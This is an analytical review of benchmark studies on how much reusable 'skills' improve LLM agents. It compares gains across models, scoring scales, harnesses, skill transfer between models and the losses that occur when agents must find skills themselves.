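The MiniMax comparison can help someone choose a cheap model, but it doesn't show that skills narrow the gap between models, because only MiniMax was given them. GLM 5.1 leads by 14.6 points when neither model has the skills and by 23.5 when both do. MiniMax's 2.2-point advantage over GLM 5.1 without skills is also well within the noise for 87 tasks.

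A better check is how widely scores vary across the 18 configurations. The standard deviation is 9.8 points without skills and 11.5 with them. If we leave out Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which barely improved, the figures are 9.0 and 8.9. So skills raised most scores without narrowing the differences between configurations.

*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim that smaller models gain more from skills. The researchers work at Tessl, which runs a registry of skills. They tested 19 configurations on about 1,000 tasks generated from 500 public skills. In their results, GPT-5.4 nano gained 18.9 points and GPT-5.4 gained 13.9, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 16.2.

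GPT-5.4 nano with a skill also outscored GPT-5.4 without one, by 81.9 to 74.2, at about a thirteenth of the cost. But half of this score measures whether the agent follows preferences written in the skill, such as which library to use, and an agent without the skill can only guess those. On the other half, which measures whether the agent completes the job, the two were roughly equal, at 93.4 for nano with a skill and 92.0 for GPT-5.4 without one.

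### The case for amplification

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest no-skill score in SkillsBench, 16.0%, and gained only 4.1 points with skills. This may be partly because it opened the task's skill in only 46.4% of runs, the lowest rate of any configuration. It passed 29.8% of those runs and about 12% of the rest, although it may have opened skills more often on easier tasks.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the strongest statistical pattern using *SkillForgeBench*, a benchmark of 842 tasks, each built from a different public skill. They ran eight models in OpenHands and had another model judge the results against a list of checks. The partial score is the share of checks an agent passes, and the strict score counts a task only if the agent passes every check.

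Skills raised the eight partial scores by similar amounts, between 5.1 and 7.4 points. But gains in strict scores ranged from 5.8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 19.2 for Claude Opus 4.8, and models with higher no-skill scores gained more. These strict gains had a correlation of 0.95 with no-skill partial scores and 0.97 with no-skill strict scores.

Much of this pattern could come from the arithmetic of strict scoring. If a task has *k* independent checks and an agent passes each with probability *q*, it passes them all with probability

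$$q^k$$

With skills, the share of checks Opus passed rose from 79.8% to 85.7%, and Haiku's rose by nearly the same amount, from 64.3% to 70.0%. On a task with eight independent checks, the median number, these gains would raise Opus's strict score from 16% to 29% and Haiku's from 3% to 6%. Real checks aren't independent, but the results follow the same pattern. Opus's strict gain was about twice Haiku's on tasks with at most five checks (22.6 and 11.2 points) and more than four times as large on tasks with ten or more (16.6 and 3.7).

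A user who needs every requirement met benefits more from giving the skill to Opus, but the strict scores aren't good evidence that Haiku fails to follow the skill.

The checks on how each agent worked are more informative. With the skill, Haiku scored 84.6% for following the prescribed steps, not far below Opus's 94.1%, but only 60.8% for testing and correcting its work, against Opus's 87.3%. Haiku seems to have failed to follow the harder parts of the advice. But Li, Zhou and colleagues didn't score these habits without the skill, so we can't tell how much the skill changed them.

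### The choice of scale can reverse the answer

Suppose a model's pass rate rises from $p_0$ without skills to $p_1$ with them. The uplift in points is $p_1 - p_0$. Normalised gain divides this by the room left for improvement:

$$g = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

It is the share of the model's failures that the skill removes, on balance. The log-odds change instead compares the odds of passing, meaning the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing:

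$$\Delta_{\text{log-odds}} = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

A log-odds change of 0.7 means the odds roughly doubled. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is smaller than one from 85% to 95%, because the second makes failure much rarer.

Here are two configurations from SkillsBench:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 in Codex | DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenHands | Larger gain |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Pass rate without skills | 46.8% | 26.9% | |
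| Pass rate with skills | 66.5% | 50.1% | |
| Gain in points | +19.7 | +23.2 | DeepSeek |
| Normalised gain | 37.0% | 31.8% | GPT-5.5 |
| Log-odds change | +0.81 | +1.00 | DeepSeek |
| Gain relative to starting score | 42% | 86% | DeepSeek |

DeepSeek solved more additional tasks, but GPT-5.5 eliminated a larger share of its failures. Both descriptions are correct.

The last row shows why papers that report relative gains tend to find that weaker models gain more. Dividing by a low starting score makes almost any improvement look large. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of research on skill libraries, found several studies that report larger relative gains for weaker models. It treats the pattern as a hypothesis because the studies use different harnesses, context limits and definitions of gain.

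The scale also matters for whole benchmarks. This table gives the correlation between models' no-skill scores and their gains. A positive correlation means stronger models tended to gain more (amplification), and a negative one means weaker models did (levelling).

| Results | Points | Normalised gain | Log-odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SkillsBench, 18 configurations | −0.03 | +0.32 | −0.20 |
| SkillForgeBench, strict scores | +0.97 | +0.97 | +0.15 |
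| SkillForgeBench, partial scores | +0.45 | +0.92 | +0.87 |

With only 18 configurations, none of the SkillsBench correlations is distinguishable from zero. In SkillForgeBench, measuring gains in log-odds instead of points makes amplification nearly disappear from the strict scores but appear in the partial scores, where the gains had looked almost uniform. SkillForgeBench therefore still supports amplification, but the evidence now comes from the partial scores instead of the strict scores that first made it look so strong.

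The right scale depends on the question, and a researcher should choose it before seeing the results. A company counting finished jobs should use points, and one counting failures that need human repair should use normalised gain. Log-odds are useful for testing whether a skill improves ability by the same amount in models with different starting scores.

### Ceilings, floors and noisy starting points

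A model can't gain much if it already passes nearly every task. *SKILLS* (2026), a study of telecommunications tasks, gives an example of this ceiling effect. GLM-5 Turbo had the highest no-skill score of the models tested, 73.0%, and the smallest overall gain, 5.4 points. In one area it already scored 100% without the skill, so the skill could only lower its score, which fell by 25 points. On complex scenarios, however, skills added about 33 points regardless of a model's overall starting score.

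Normalised gain is meant to correct for the ceiling, but it treats 100% as achievable. On some SkillsBench tasks, every configuration failed even with skills. If only 80% of the tasks could be passed, GPT-5.5's normalised gain in Codex would be 59% rather than 37%, and DeepSeek's would be 44% rather than 32%. The correction also becomes erratic when scores are close to 100%, where a rise from 96% to 98% counts as a 50% gain.

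Very weak models have the opposite problem. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested skills for investment management and gave each agent at most 12 turns. Microsoft's small Phi-4 model ran out of turns on nearly every task and scored zero with and without skills. The skills might have improved its work, but the test could not detect this. Log-odds are undefined at a score of zero, and just above zero a single extra pass changes them a lot. Going from one pass in 100 to two is a log-odds gain of 0.70, about the same as Kimi K2.6's strict gain in SkillForgeBench.

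Noise creates a subtler bias that makes weaker models seem to gain more. Suppose two identical models would each pass 40% of tasks without a skill and 60% with it if the test were long enough. In a short test without the skill, one might score 36% and the other 44% by chance. If both then score 60% with the skill, their measured gains are 24 and 16 points, so the model that looked weaker seems to gain more even though the two are identical.

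This happens because the no-skill score is used to measure both a model's strength and its gain. Any error that lowers the starting score raises the gain by the same amount. In SkillsBench, the noise from repeated runs is at most about 3 points per score, which is small compared with the differences between models. Noise matters more when the models are similar in strength or when each has only a few runs. It is unlikely to explain the SkillForgeBench pattern, since it pushes the correlation in the other direction. One solution is to measure the models' strength on separate tasks.

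### Model strength or harness?

In SkillsBench, whether the weaker or stronger Claude model appears to gain more depends on the harness chosen for each model. In OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 13.6 points and the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11.1, so the weaker model seems to gain more. But Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code, so the stronger model seems to gain more if that result is compared with Sonnet's in OpenHands.

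Opus gained less in OpenHands than in Claude Code, even though it opened the skills in more of its runs there (74.3% versus 68.2%), so how often it opened them probably doesn't explain the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, gained more in Gemini CLI, where it opened the skills in 90.4% of runs, than in OpenHands, where it opened them in 54.0%.

Restricting SkillsBench to OpenHands removes this problem and leaves 15 models. The correlation between starting score and gain in points is then −0.14, still close to zero.

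*FinSkillBench* shows how much a second harness can change the ranking. Bek and colleagues ran most of their models in their own harness and again in Hermes Agent, with scores from 0 to 1:

| Model | Gain in their own harness | Gain in Hermes Agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.405 | +0.414 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.298 | +0.144 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.125 | +0.490 |
| GLM 5.1 | +0.011 | +0.383 |

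GLM 5.1 appears unable to use skills in one harness and very good at using them in the other. Bek and colleagues conclude that gains don't simply rise with a model's strength, which seems right. But the no-skill condition also removed the finance tools, so the measured gains combine the benefit of the advice with that of tools such as a portfolio optimiser. In Hermes Agent, the two conditions used different mixes of tasks, which makes the individual gains less exact.

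Models can gain very different amounts from skills even with the same harness and nearly the same starting score. In the Tessl study, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran in Claude Code. Without skills, Kimi scored 69.0 and Sonnet scored 69.4. With skills, Kimi gained 7.1 points and Sonnet gained 22.1. Kimi gained 20.6 points in SkillsBench, above that benchmark's average, so it isn't generally bad at using skills.

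### When the same skill helps one model and harms another

Changing the scale can alter the size of a gain, but it can't turn a loss into a gain. That makes the results from Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, harder to explain away. They gave strong and weak models the same skills and ran them in the same harness. These are the changes in pass rate, in points:

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
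|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Editing spreadsheets (200 tasks) | +8.5 | −8.5 | +10.0 |
| Questions on US Treasury documents (70) | +4.2 | −7.1 | −8.5 |
| Data analysis (150) | +4.0 | +4.0 | −6.0 |

Two small Qwen models also got worse, by 6.5 points on spreadsheets and 12.0 on data analysis, while a much larger Qwen model improved on both. In total, the weak models got worse in six of eight comparisons.

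Lan and colleagues think strong models fill in steps that a skill leaves unstated. In one example, GPT-5.4 inspected a file before editing it and checked the result afterwards, although the skill didn't spell out either step. A weaker model skipped both and failed. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* describes a similar difference with spreadsheets, where skills led GPT-5.4 to check its work more carefully but led the small Qwen3.5-9B to attempt complicated workflows that it often couldn't finish.

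The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Lan and colleagues chose skills that already helped the strong models, which excluded any skill that helped only weak ones. The losses on the Treasury questions amount to just five or six tasks. The smallest Qwen model also answered slightly more sub-questions correctly with the data-analysis skills, even though its rate of fully correct tasks fell from 19.3% to 7.3%.

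They then had a model compare the strong and weak agents' runs and rewrite each skill to spell out the missing steps. With the rewritten skills, all eight weak configurations did better than with no skill. GPT-5.4 improved too, although nobody had adapted the skills for it.

Which model gained more depended on the version of the rewritten spreadsheet skill. The version adapted for GPT-4.1-mini raised that model's pass rate by 33.0 points over no skill and GPT-5.4's by 17.5. The version adapted for GPT-5.4-mini raised that model's pass rate by only 3.5 points and GPT-5.4's by 22.3. So whether a skill narrows or widens the gap between weaker and stronger models can depend on how its author writes it.

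### Perhaps the middle gains most

Models of intermediate strength may gain the most, because the weakest models may be unable to follow a skill and the strongest may already do much of what it recommends.

The Tessl results fit this pattern better than the claim that smaller models gain more. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, the weakest model, gained 5.5 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19.7, Sonnet 4.6 gained 22.1 and Opus 4.8 gained 16.2. In log-odds, the gains were 0.24, 1.07, 1.56 and 1.36, in the same order, so Sonnet still gained the most, but Opus gained more than Haiku. These results call for some caution because Sonnet 4.6, which gained the most, also graded all the work.

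The model strength at which gains peak probably varies with the task. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* tested six models, each with skills extracted from its own earlier runs. In simulated household tasks, GPT-5.4 gained 4.9 points on average and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 1.6. In web search, Flash-Lite gained 5.3, the most of any model, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.0. The study concludes that a skill's usefulness doesn't depend on a model's size or starting score. But the models received different skills, so the results reflect the quality of the skills as well as each model's ability to use them.

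### A test that could separate the hypotheses

The SkillCenter experiments come close to separating a lack of know-how from an inability to apply it. They tested invented conventions, which no model could pass without the skill, so the uplift directly measured how well each model could apply the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest on familiar tasks, gained clearly less than the other three models, which favours amplification. But it outscored the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the models only had to find and repeat a fact, so stronger models seem to have an advantage only when they must apply the advice.

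A larger version could test several models from each of several families in one harness, then repeat the tests in a second. The testers would load every skill in full and measure each model's strength beforehand on other tasks.

They would also need to vary two things independently:

- **Whether the models already have the know-how.** Levelling predicts that strong models lose their disadvantage in uplift when the rule is new to everyone.
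- **How explicit the skill is.** Amplification predicts that weak models catch up when the skill spells out every step. Both versions should contain the same facts and be equally long.

Testers should choose tasks that no model almost always passes or almost always fails, and report both partial-credit and strict scores on a scale chosen in advance. They could then use a mixed-effects regression to estimate how uplift changes with model strength, including a curved term in case models of middling strength gain the most.

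Comparing two models' uplifts requires more tasks than measuring one model's uplift. Under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size illustration, detecting a 10-point difference between two models' uplifts takes about 192 tasks if their results are independent, twice as many as detecting a 10-point uplift in one model. It takes somewhat fewer if both models tend to benefit on the same tasks.

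## Does a skill that helps one model help another?

A skill that helps one model usually helps another, but not reliably. When researchers give a model skills that came from another model, its average score tends to rise. But in the largest test, which covered 120 combinations, about 30% of transfers lowered the recipient's score.

### The crossed design

A proper test of transfer needs several author models and several recipients, and every recipient has to try every author's skills:

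1. Each author model writes skills from the same source material.
2. The researchers freeze the skills, so nobody can adapt them to a particular recipient.
3. Each recipient attempts the same tasks in the same harness, with no skill and then with each author's skills.
4. The researchers subtract each recipient's own no-skill score from its other scores.

Without the last step, a strong recipient would make every author look good.

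*Work2Skill* (2026) contains the smallest possible version, with two authors and two recipients. People recorded themselves doing 64 office and everyday tasks on a computer, such as booking a restaurant table. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B each studied the recordings and wrote skills, and then each model attempted the tasks with both sets. These are the gains in success rate, in points:

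| Author | GPT-5.5 as recipient | Qwen3.5-9B as recipient | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | +25.0 | +7.8 | +16.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +15.6 | +6.3 | +10.9 |
| Average | +20.3 | +7.0 | |

The author effect is the difference between the row averages. GPT-5.5's skills added 5.5 points more than Qwen's. The recipient effect is the difference between the column averages, so GPT-5.5 gained 13.3 points more than Qwen did. The interaction measures how much the author effect depends on the recipient:

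$$(25.00 - 15.62) - (7.81 - 6.25) = 9.38 - 1.56 \approx 7.8$$

GPT-5.5 scored 9.4 points higher with the better author's skills than with the weaker author's, while Qwen scored only 1.6 points higher. A strong recipient may make better use of a good skill, or each model may work best with skills it wrote itself. Both explanations would produce the same interaction in a two-by-two table, so distinguishing them requires testing more models.

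The task counts are small. GPT-5.5 solved 31 tasks with its own skills and 25 with Qwen's, while Qwen solved nine with GPT-5.5's skills and eight with its own. If GPT-5.5 solved 12 tasks only with its own skills and six only with Qwen's, McNemar's test would give p = 0.24 for the six-task difference.

The recipient effect also depends on the scoring. *Work2Skill* reports a second score that gives partial credit. On this score, GPT-5.5 gained 10.5 points with its own skills and 1.1 with Qwen's, while Qwen gained 12.4 with GPT-5.5's skills and 9.8 with its own. The author effect is 6.0 points and the interaction is 6.9, much as before, but the recipient effect is −5.3, so Qwen appears to gain more. This is the scale problem from the comparison of weaker and stronger models. It affects the author effect less because the author effect compares two results from the same recipient, so the no-skill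 score cancels out.

In all four pairings, the model scored higher with the skill than without one, but the skills came from recordings of the test tasks themselves. The researchers also wrote a variant of each task, for example by changing the destination or date. On the variants, GPT-5.5's gain from its own skills fell from 25.0 to 9.4 points, mostly because it scored higher without skills. Its score with skills barely changed (48.4% on the original tasks, 46.9% on the variants). The researchers did not test models with each other's skills on the variants, so the results for swapped skills apply only to the original tasks.

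### What makes a good source?

In *SkillCraft*, Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026) ran a four-by-four test with Claude, Gemini, GLM and MiniMax models. The skills are short programs. When an agent finds a sequence of tool calls that works, it saves the sequence as code, which another agent can run with new inputs.

With Claude's skills, all four recipients passed all eight test tasks and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens. MiniMax's skills did much worse, with results ranging from 18% fewer tokens to 48% more, depending on the recipient. Models didn't always do best with their own skills. Gemini used 14.8% fewer tokens with its own skills and at least 54% fewer with Claude's.

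Chen and colleagues conclude that the quality of the model that writes a skill matters more than the ability of the model that uses it. The token figures fit this fairly well, but the model using the skill clearly matters too, since Gemini's skills reduced Claude's token use by 69.2% and Gemini's own by 14.8%. The success rates are less informative. Without skills, Claude passed 20 of the benchmark's 21 hard tasks and MiniMax passed 18, so either could easily pass eight in a row without help. GLM passed only 12, which would give it about a 1% chance of passing eight similar tasks, so Claude's skills probably contributed to its perfect score.

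The 120 transfers come from *SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used the same six models as sources and recipients on four benchmarks covering household tasks, science experiments, web navigation and social reasoning. Pairing each source with the other five models on each benchmark gives 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 combinations, each with 100 tasks.

GPT-5.4-mini wrote every skill by studying the successful and failed runs of a "source" model, which varied. The system then tested each skill on its source model and replaced any that didn't help enough with an empty skill.

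In 70% of the transfers, the recipient's score rose or stayed the same, and in 42% it rose by more than 5 points. That 42% is far more than chance would produce. If per-task differences have a standard deviation of 35 to 50 points, a useless skill would raise the score by more than 5 points in only about 8% to 16% of such tests.

The 70% figure makes transfer look safer than it is, because an empty skill counts as "no change" and so can never be a loss. For example, if 30 of the 120 transfers involved empty skills, the roughly 36 losses would all be among the other 90, a loss rate of 40% rather than 30%.

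Losses were much rarer when the source model was also the recipient. In the main experiment, which covered more models and benchmarks, only 5 of 80 results were negative. This is unsurprising because the system had already tested each skill on the model that would use it. Nobody had tested the skill on the other five models, so a developer who wants to use it with one of them should repeat the test.

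The strongest models didn't produce the most useful skills. On average, the best skills came from the small Qwen-2.5-7B on household tasks and from GPT-5.4-nano on science experiments. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) also found that skills built from weaker models' runs transferred better on workplace tasks. They suggest that imperfect runs contain more useful information, perhaps because those runs show which mistakes to avoid. This doesn't contradict SkillCraft, where a weak model has to write working code rather than supply mistakes for another model to learn from.

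Belikova and colleagues report a test accuracy of 73.1% with skills built from several models' runs, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% with skills built from one model's runs. Advice that fits several models' failures is less likely to be specific to one model. But pooling can also help just by providing more runs, so a fair comparison requires building each skill from the same number of runs.

The same study shows why testers should avoid changing the model and the kind of task at the same time. A PDF skill refined on project managers' tasks raised scores on those tasks by 11.7 points, and one refined on data scientists' tasks raised scores on theirs by 6.2 points. When the researchers swapped the two skills, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

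### Testing only skills that already worked

*SkillRevise* took skills that GPT-5.5 had written and revised for SkillsBench tasks and gave them, unchanged, to four other models. It tested 57 tasks, all of which GPT-5.5 had solved:

| Recipient | No skill | GPT-5.5's skills | Skills revised for the recipient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 |
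| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 |

Every model that received the skills solved 3 to 17 more tasks. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code, so the skills also helped when the harness changed.

However, the choice of tasks favours transfer. It leaves out every skill that had failed with its own author, and a person choosing skills for a new model usually couldn't filter them this way. Opus solved 17 more tasks with the skills, a gain of 30 points on the 57 selected tasks. If the skills achieved nothing on the other 29 tasks in the benchmark, the gain would be 20 points on the full set of 86.

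That lower figure is a reasonable minimum. In the main results, the four recipients' no-skill totals on all 86 tasks match their totals on these 57. None of them seems to have solved any of the other 29 without a skill, so a skill couldn't have lowered their scores on those tasks. By the same reasoning, the minimum gain is about 15 points for DeepSeek, 6 for Qwen and 3 for Kimi. The filter can therefore exaggerate the gains by up to half, but it can't have turned losses into gains.

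The last column is weaker evidence than it seems that recipients need their own versions of a skill. GPT-5.5 wrote those skills too, but it revised them after seeing how the recipient failed, and the revision process could run each task up to four times and keep the best result. The recipient would have passed some of the extra tasks with any decent skill and three more attempts. Giving the transferred skills the same number of attempts would show how much of the difference comes from tailoring.

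Robots provide some of the largest gains. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, had general-purpose models control a robot arm by writing code. After finishing a task, a model saved a skill containing advice, working code and notes on failures. The researchers then gave skills from four other models to Kimi K3, which had ten simulated tasks to do, each from five starting arrangements:

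| Source of skills | Success in first attempt (%) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 12 | 181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 87 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58 | 101 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | 52 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 55 |

The source models had built the skills using one of the five arrangements, so a fifth of the test partly repeated that earlier work. This overlap can't explain the result. Even if Kimi had succeeded in all ten runs on that arrangement with Sol's skills and in none of the ten without skills, it would still have succeeded in 28% of the remaining runs with the skills and 15% without.

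On real robots, Astra's skills raised Sol's success rate from 13.3% (4 of 30 trials) to 70.0% (21 of 30). Sol had failed all five attempts at pressing a button, but succeeded in all five with Astra's skill.

Much of the benefit may come from the code in the skills. In a separate test, Sol succeeded on its first attempt 67.5% of the time with its own skills, 27.5% without any skill, and 15.0% with its own skills after their code was removed. Removing the code made little difference to the first-attempt success of the other three models. So these results may not apply to the typical public skill, which is a single text file.

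### Do models agree on which skills help?

Yang and Fan found no sign that a skill that helps one model also tends to help another. Their web development benchmark has 117 pairs of a skill and a matching project, and the skills slightly lowered the average scores of all four models tested. They calculated each model's uplift on every pair, then correlated the uplifts of every two models. If a skill that helps Claude Sonnet 4 also tends to help GPT-5.1, their correlation should be positive. The six correlations ranged from −0.08 to +0.12 and averaged zero.

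In the most striking case, a database skill raised Sonnet's score on one project by 33 points and lowered DeepSeek's and Qwen's by 22. Yang and Fan conclude that it is unsafe to test a skill on a leading model and then deploy it on a cheaper one.

The advice is sensible, but noise could explain much of the result. Each uplift is the difference between two averages of only three runs. GPT-5.1's reported interval implies that its uplifts have a standard deviation of about 11 points across the 117 pairs. Chance alone would produce that much spread if a project's score had a standard deviation of 13 points across identical runs. That much variation is plausible, because 13 points is less than three of a project's 20 tasks, and one early failure can end the whole chain.

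Noise pulls a correlation towards zero:

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two models' uplifts, the share of the variance that reflects real differences between pairs. If both are 0.25, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.13. The average of the six measured correlations has a margin of error of at least ±0.08, so a weak relationship could easily go undetected. A strong one is less likely to be missed, because noise would have to make up 90% of the variance for a true correlation of 0.8 to appear as 0.08.

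Yang and Fan also report that 74% of pairs helped at least one model and hurt at least one other. This adds almost nothing to the correlations. Given how often each model gained and lost overall, about 70% of pairs would split this way even if the four models' results were unrelated. Unrelated results would also show all four models gaining in about 1% of pairs and all four losing in about 6%, and the actual figures are 1% and 4%. Useless skills and noisy tests would give the same pattern as skills that suit different models.

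One could settle much of this by calculating each model's uplifts separately from the first and second runs in each condition, then correlating the two sets. If Sonnet's first set doesn't predict its own second set, it can't be expected to predict GPT-5.1's. But if each model's two sets do correlate, the near-zero correlations between models are evidence that the pattern of uplifts differs from model to model.

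The results probably don't carry over to skills with large effects. Gains are much larger in SkillsBench, and for most pairs of configurations there, whichever of two tasks gained more under one configuration usually gained more under the other.

### The retention ratio

Some studies measure transfer without using the recipient's no-skill score at all. *SKILLADAM* (2026), which presents a method for improving skills over repeated trials, developed skills with GPT-5.5 and then gave them to GPT-5.4-mini. It reports a retention ratio:

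$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{recipient's score with the skill}}{\text{author's score with the skill}}$$

Suppose the author scores 80% with a skill, and the recipient scores 65% both with and without it. The recipient's uplift is zero, even though its retention is 65/80, or 81%, which can look like a successful transfer.

The paper's own results include a worse case, in which a skill with a retention of 76.1% lowered the score of the model using it. The skill came from the rival method SkillOpt, and the test was ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. GPT-5.4-mini scored 66.4% with the skill and 73.1% with no skill.

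Here are the results for the skills from *SKILLADAM* itself, with the uplifts worked out from the published scores:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 uplift (points) | GPT-5.4-mini uplift (points) | Retention (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Document images | +13.5 | +19.8 | 98.8 |
| Household tasks | +6.0 | +9.7 | 92.4 |
| Open-domain questions | +9.8 | +3.0 | 90.2 |
| Spreadsheets | +39.3 | +28.9 | 80.1 |
| Treasury documents | +39.0 | +33.7 | 77.4 |
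| Research mathematics | +30.1 | +18.4 | 48.9 |

The mathematics skill has the lowest retention, yet it added 18.4 points, six times as much as the skill for open-domain questions did. Its retention is low because GPT-5.4-mini is much worse at mathematics than GPT-5.5, with or without the skill.

A skill can reduce retention even when it helps both models. On the open-domain questions, GPT-5.4-mini's score without the skill was 97.7% of GPT-5.5's. The skill helped GPT-5.5 more, so retention fell to 90.2%.

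The benefit transferred well to GPT-5.4-mini, which gained on all six benchmarks, by an average of 18.9 points compared with 23.0 for GPT-5.5. It is better to report both gains than their ratio, the share of the benefit that transferred, because the ratio becomes erratic when GPT-5.5 gained little. On the household tasks, for example, it is 162%.

### When a model writes its own skill

Li and colleagues found that skills the models wrote for themselves lowered SkillsBench scores by 8 to 12 points, even though a skill might seem likely to suit the model that wrote it.

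The known faults in that experiment don't explain the drop. The higher reasoning effort should have helped, unless it caused more timeouts. The changed verifier affected only one of the 87 tasks, so it can account for at most 1.1 points. The leaked web-app solution would have raised Claude's score.

In *SkillRevise*, GPT-5.5 solved 31 of 86 SkillsBench tasks without a skill and 34 with skills it had written in a single attempt. Twelve tasks changed from fail to pass and nine from pass to fail. Across three benchmarks with 206 tasks in total, the number solved went from 79 to 78. Different writing instructions may partly explain why Li and colleagues found a large loss and *SkillRevise* found almost no change.

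Runs with self-written skills failed in different ways. In one task, the agent had to update an Excel table inside a PowerPoint presentation. GPT-5.5 succeeded without a skill, but with its own skill it turned an unrelated exchange rate of 0.127 into an error value. In another task, the agent had to speed up a shopping website. One self-written skill gave only broad advice. Another was too specific and had no alternative if its first plan fell short, and the checkout took 916 milliseconds, over the 800-millisecond limit. The agent passed with a revised skill that told it to measure the delay first, make the smallest fix that would address it, and rerun the failing check before doing anything else.

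Testing a skill before relying on it seems to matter most. Ma and colleagues revised skills for up to eight rounds. The version from the last round was on average 3.1 points worse than no skill, while the best version from any round was 8.1 points better. The 8.1-point gain is inflated because they picked the best version using the same tasks they used to measure the gain. On new tasks, the chosen skills still raised the average score of each of the eight models, by 3.3 to 10.1 points.

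Testing reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. One skill passed its test with Llama-3.1-8B, but on 255 new household tasks it fixed 51 failures and broke 57 tasks the model had been getting right.

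## How much uplift remains when the agent must find the skill itself?

Much of the uplift disappears when an agent has to find the right skill among others. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on SkillsBench tasks. The model gained 15.8 percentage points when it was given only the skills people had chosen for each task. The gain fell to 4.7 points when it had to find those skills in a collection of about 34,000, and to 3.0 points when the collection didn't contain them.

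### From library to result

Several things have to go right before a skill in a library can raise a score. Here is an invented example with 100 runs:

| Step | What has to happen | Chance | Runs left |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Present | The right skill is on the list that the agent sees | 90% | 90 |
| Noticed | The agent decides that the job calls for a skill | 90% | 81 |
| Chosen | It picks the right skill over similar ones | 80% | 65 |
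| Read | It opens the parts of the skill that matter | 90% | 58 |
| Followed | It does what the skill recommends | 85% | 50 |

Finally, the advice must be useful. Suppose the agent passes 40% of runs without a skill and would pass 70% if it always followed the right one, a gain of 30 points. It follows the right skill in only 50 of the 100 runs, so the uplift is 15 points. Half of the benefit is lost, even though no single step loses more than a fifth of the runs.

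A test with a curated skill removes the losses at "present" and "chosen", because the right skill is provided and the agent has no competing skills to choose from. The agent can still overlook, skim or ignore the skill, so the curated uplift in this example is about 21 points.

Wrong choices reduce the library's uplift further. The agent picks a similar but wrong skill in 16 runs. Suppose it also opens a wrong skill in 9 of the 10 runs where the right one is missing. If a wrong skill lowers the chance of passing from 40% to 20%, the wrong choices in these 25 runs lower the overall pass rate by 5 points, and the uplift falls from 15 points to 10.

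If the right skill adds only 6 points when the agent follows it, the 50 good runs raise the average score by 3 points and the 25 bad ones still lower it by 5. The agent then scores 2 points lower with the library than with no skills.

### Noticing a skill and following it

Agents often overlook a skill even when they don't have to choose between several. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 177 tasks, each with one relevant skill, and used a hidden checklist to record whether the agent opened the skill and how much of the skill's procedure it carried out.

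Across eight models and two harnesses, agents opened the skill in 32% to 97% of runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened it in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex. GPT-5.5 opened it in about 97% of runs in both, but then carried out 63% of the procedure in Claude Code and only 49% in Codex. No configuration carried out more than 64% of the procedure on average after opening the skill.

Agents also did some of what the skill recommended without reading it. The published averages imply that DeepSeek, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 in Claude Code carried out 37% to 38% of the procedure in runs where they never opened the skill. Their scores were 20 to 27 points higher in runs where they did open it, though the two sets of runs may have involved different kinds of task. The scores measure how closely an agent follows the skill, not how well it does the job.

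Li and colleagues audited 12 runs in Codex and Gemini CLI to find out why skills that models wrote for themselves did so badly. In 10 of those runs, the agent never listed, read or mentioned the skills.

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the main behaviour in 528 runs with a skill. In 10.0% of them, the agent misapplied or ignored the skill's guidance. Some of these agents mechanically followed plausible advice that didn't fit the situation.

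### Increasingly realistic conditions

Liu and colleagues made their test more realistic one step at a time. They used 84 tasks and ran each three times. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code:

| Condition | Pass rate (%) | Uplift (points) | Lost since previous row |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Curated skills, loaded in full | 55.4 | +20.0 | |
| Curated skills, which the agent must open | 51.2 | +15.8 | 4.2 |
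| Curated skills among distractors | 43.5 | +8.1 | 7.7 |
| Search results, curated skills in the collection | 40.1 | +4.7 | 3.4 |
| Search results, curated skills not in the collection | 38.4 | +3.0 | 1.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | | |

Adding distractors caused the largest loss, even though the agent had only five skills to choose from. Their descriptions may not reveal which skill contains the crucial detail.

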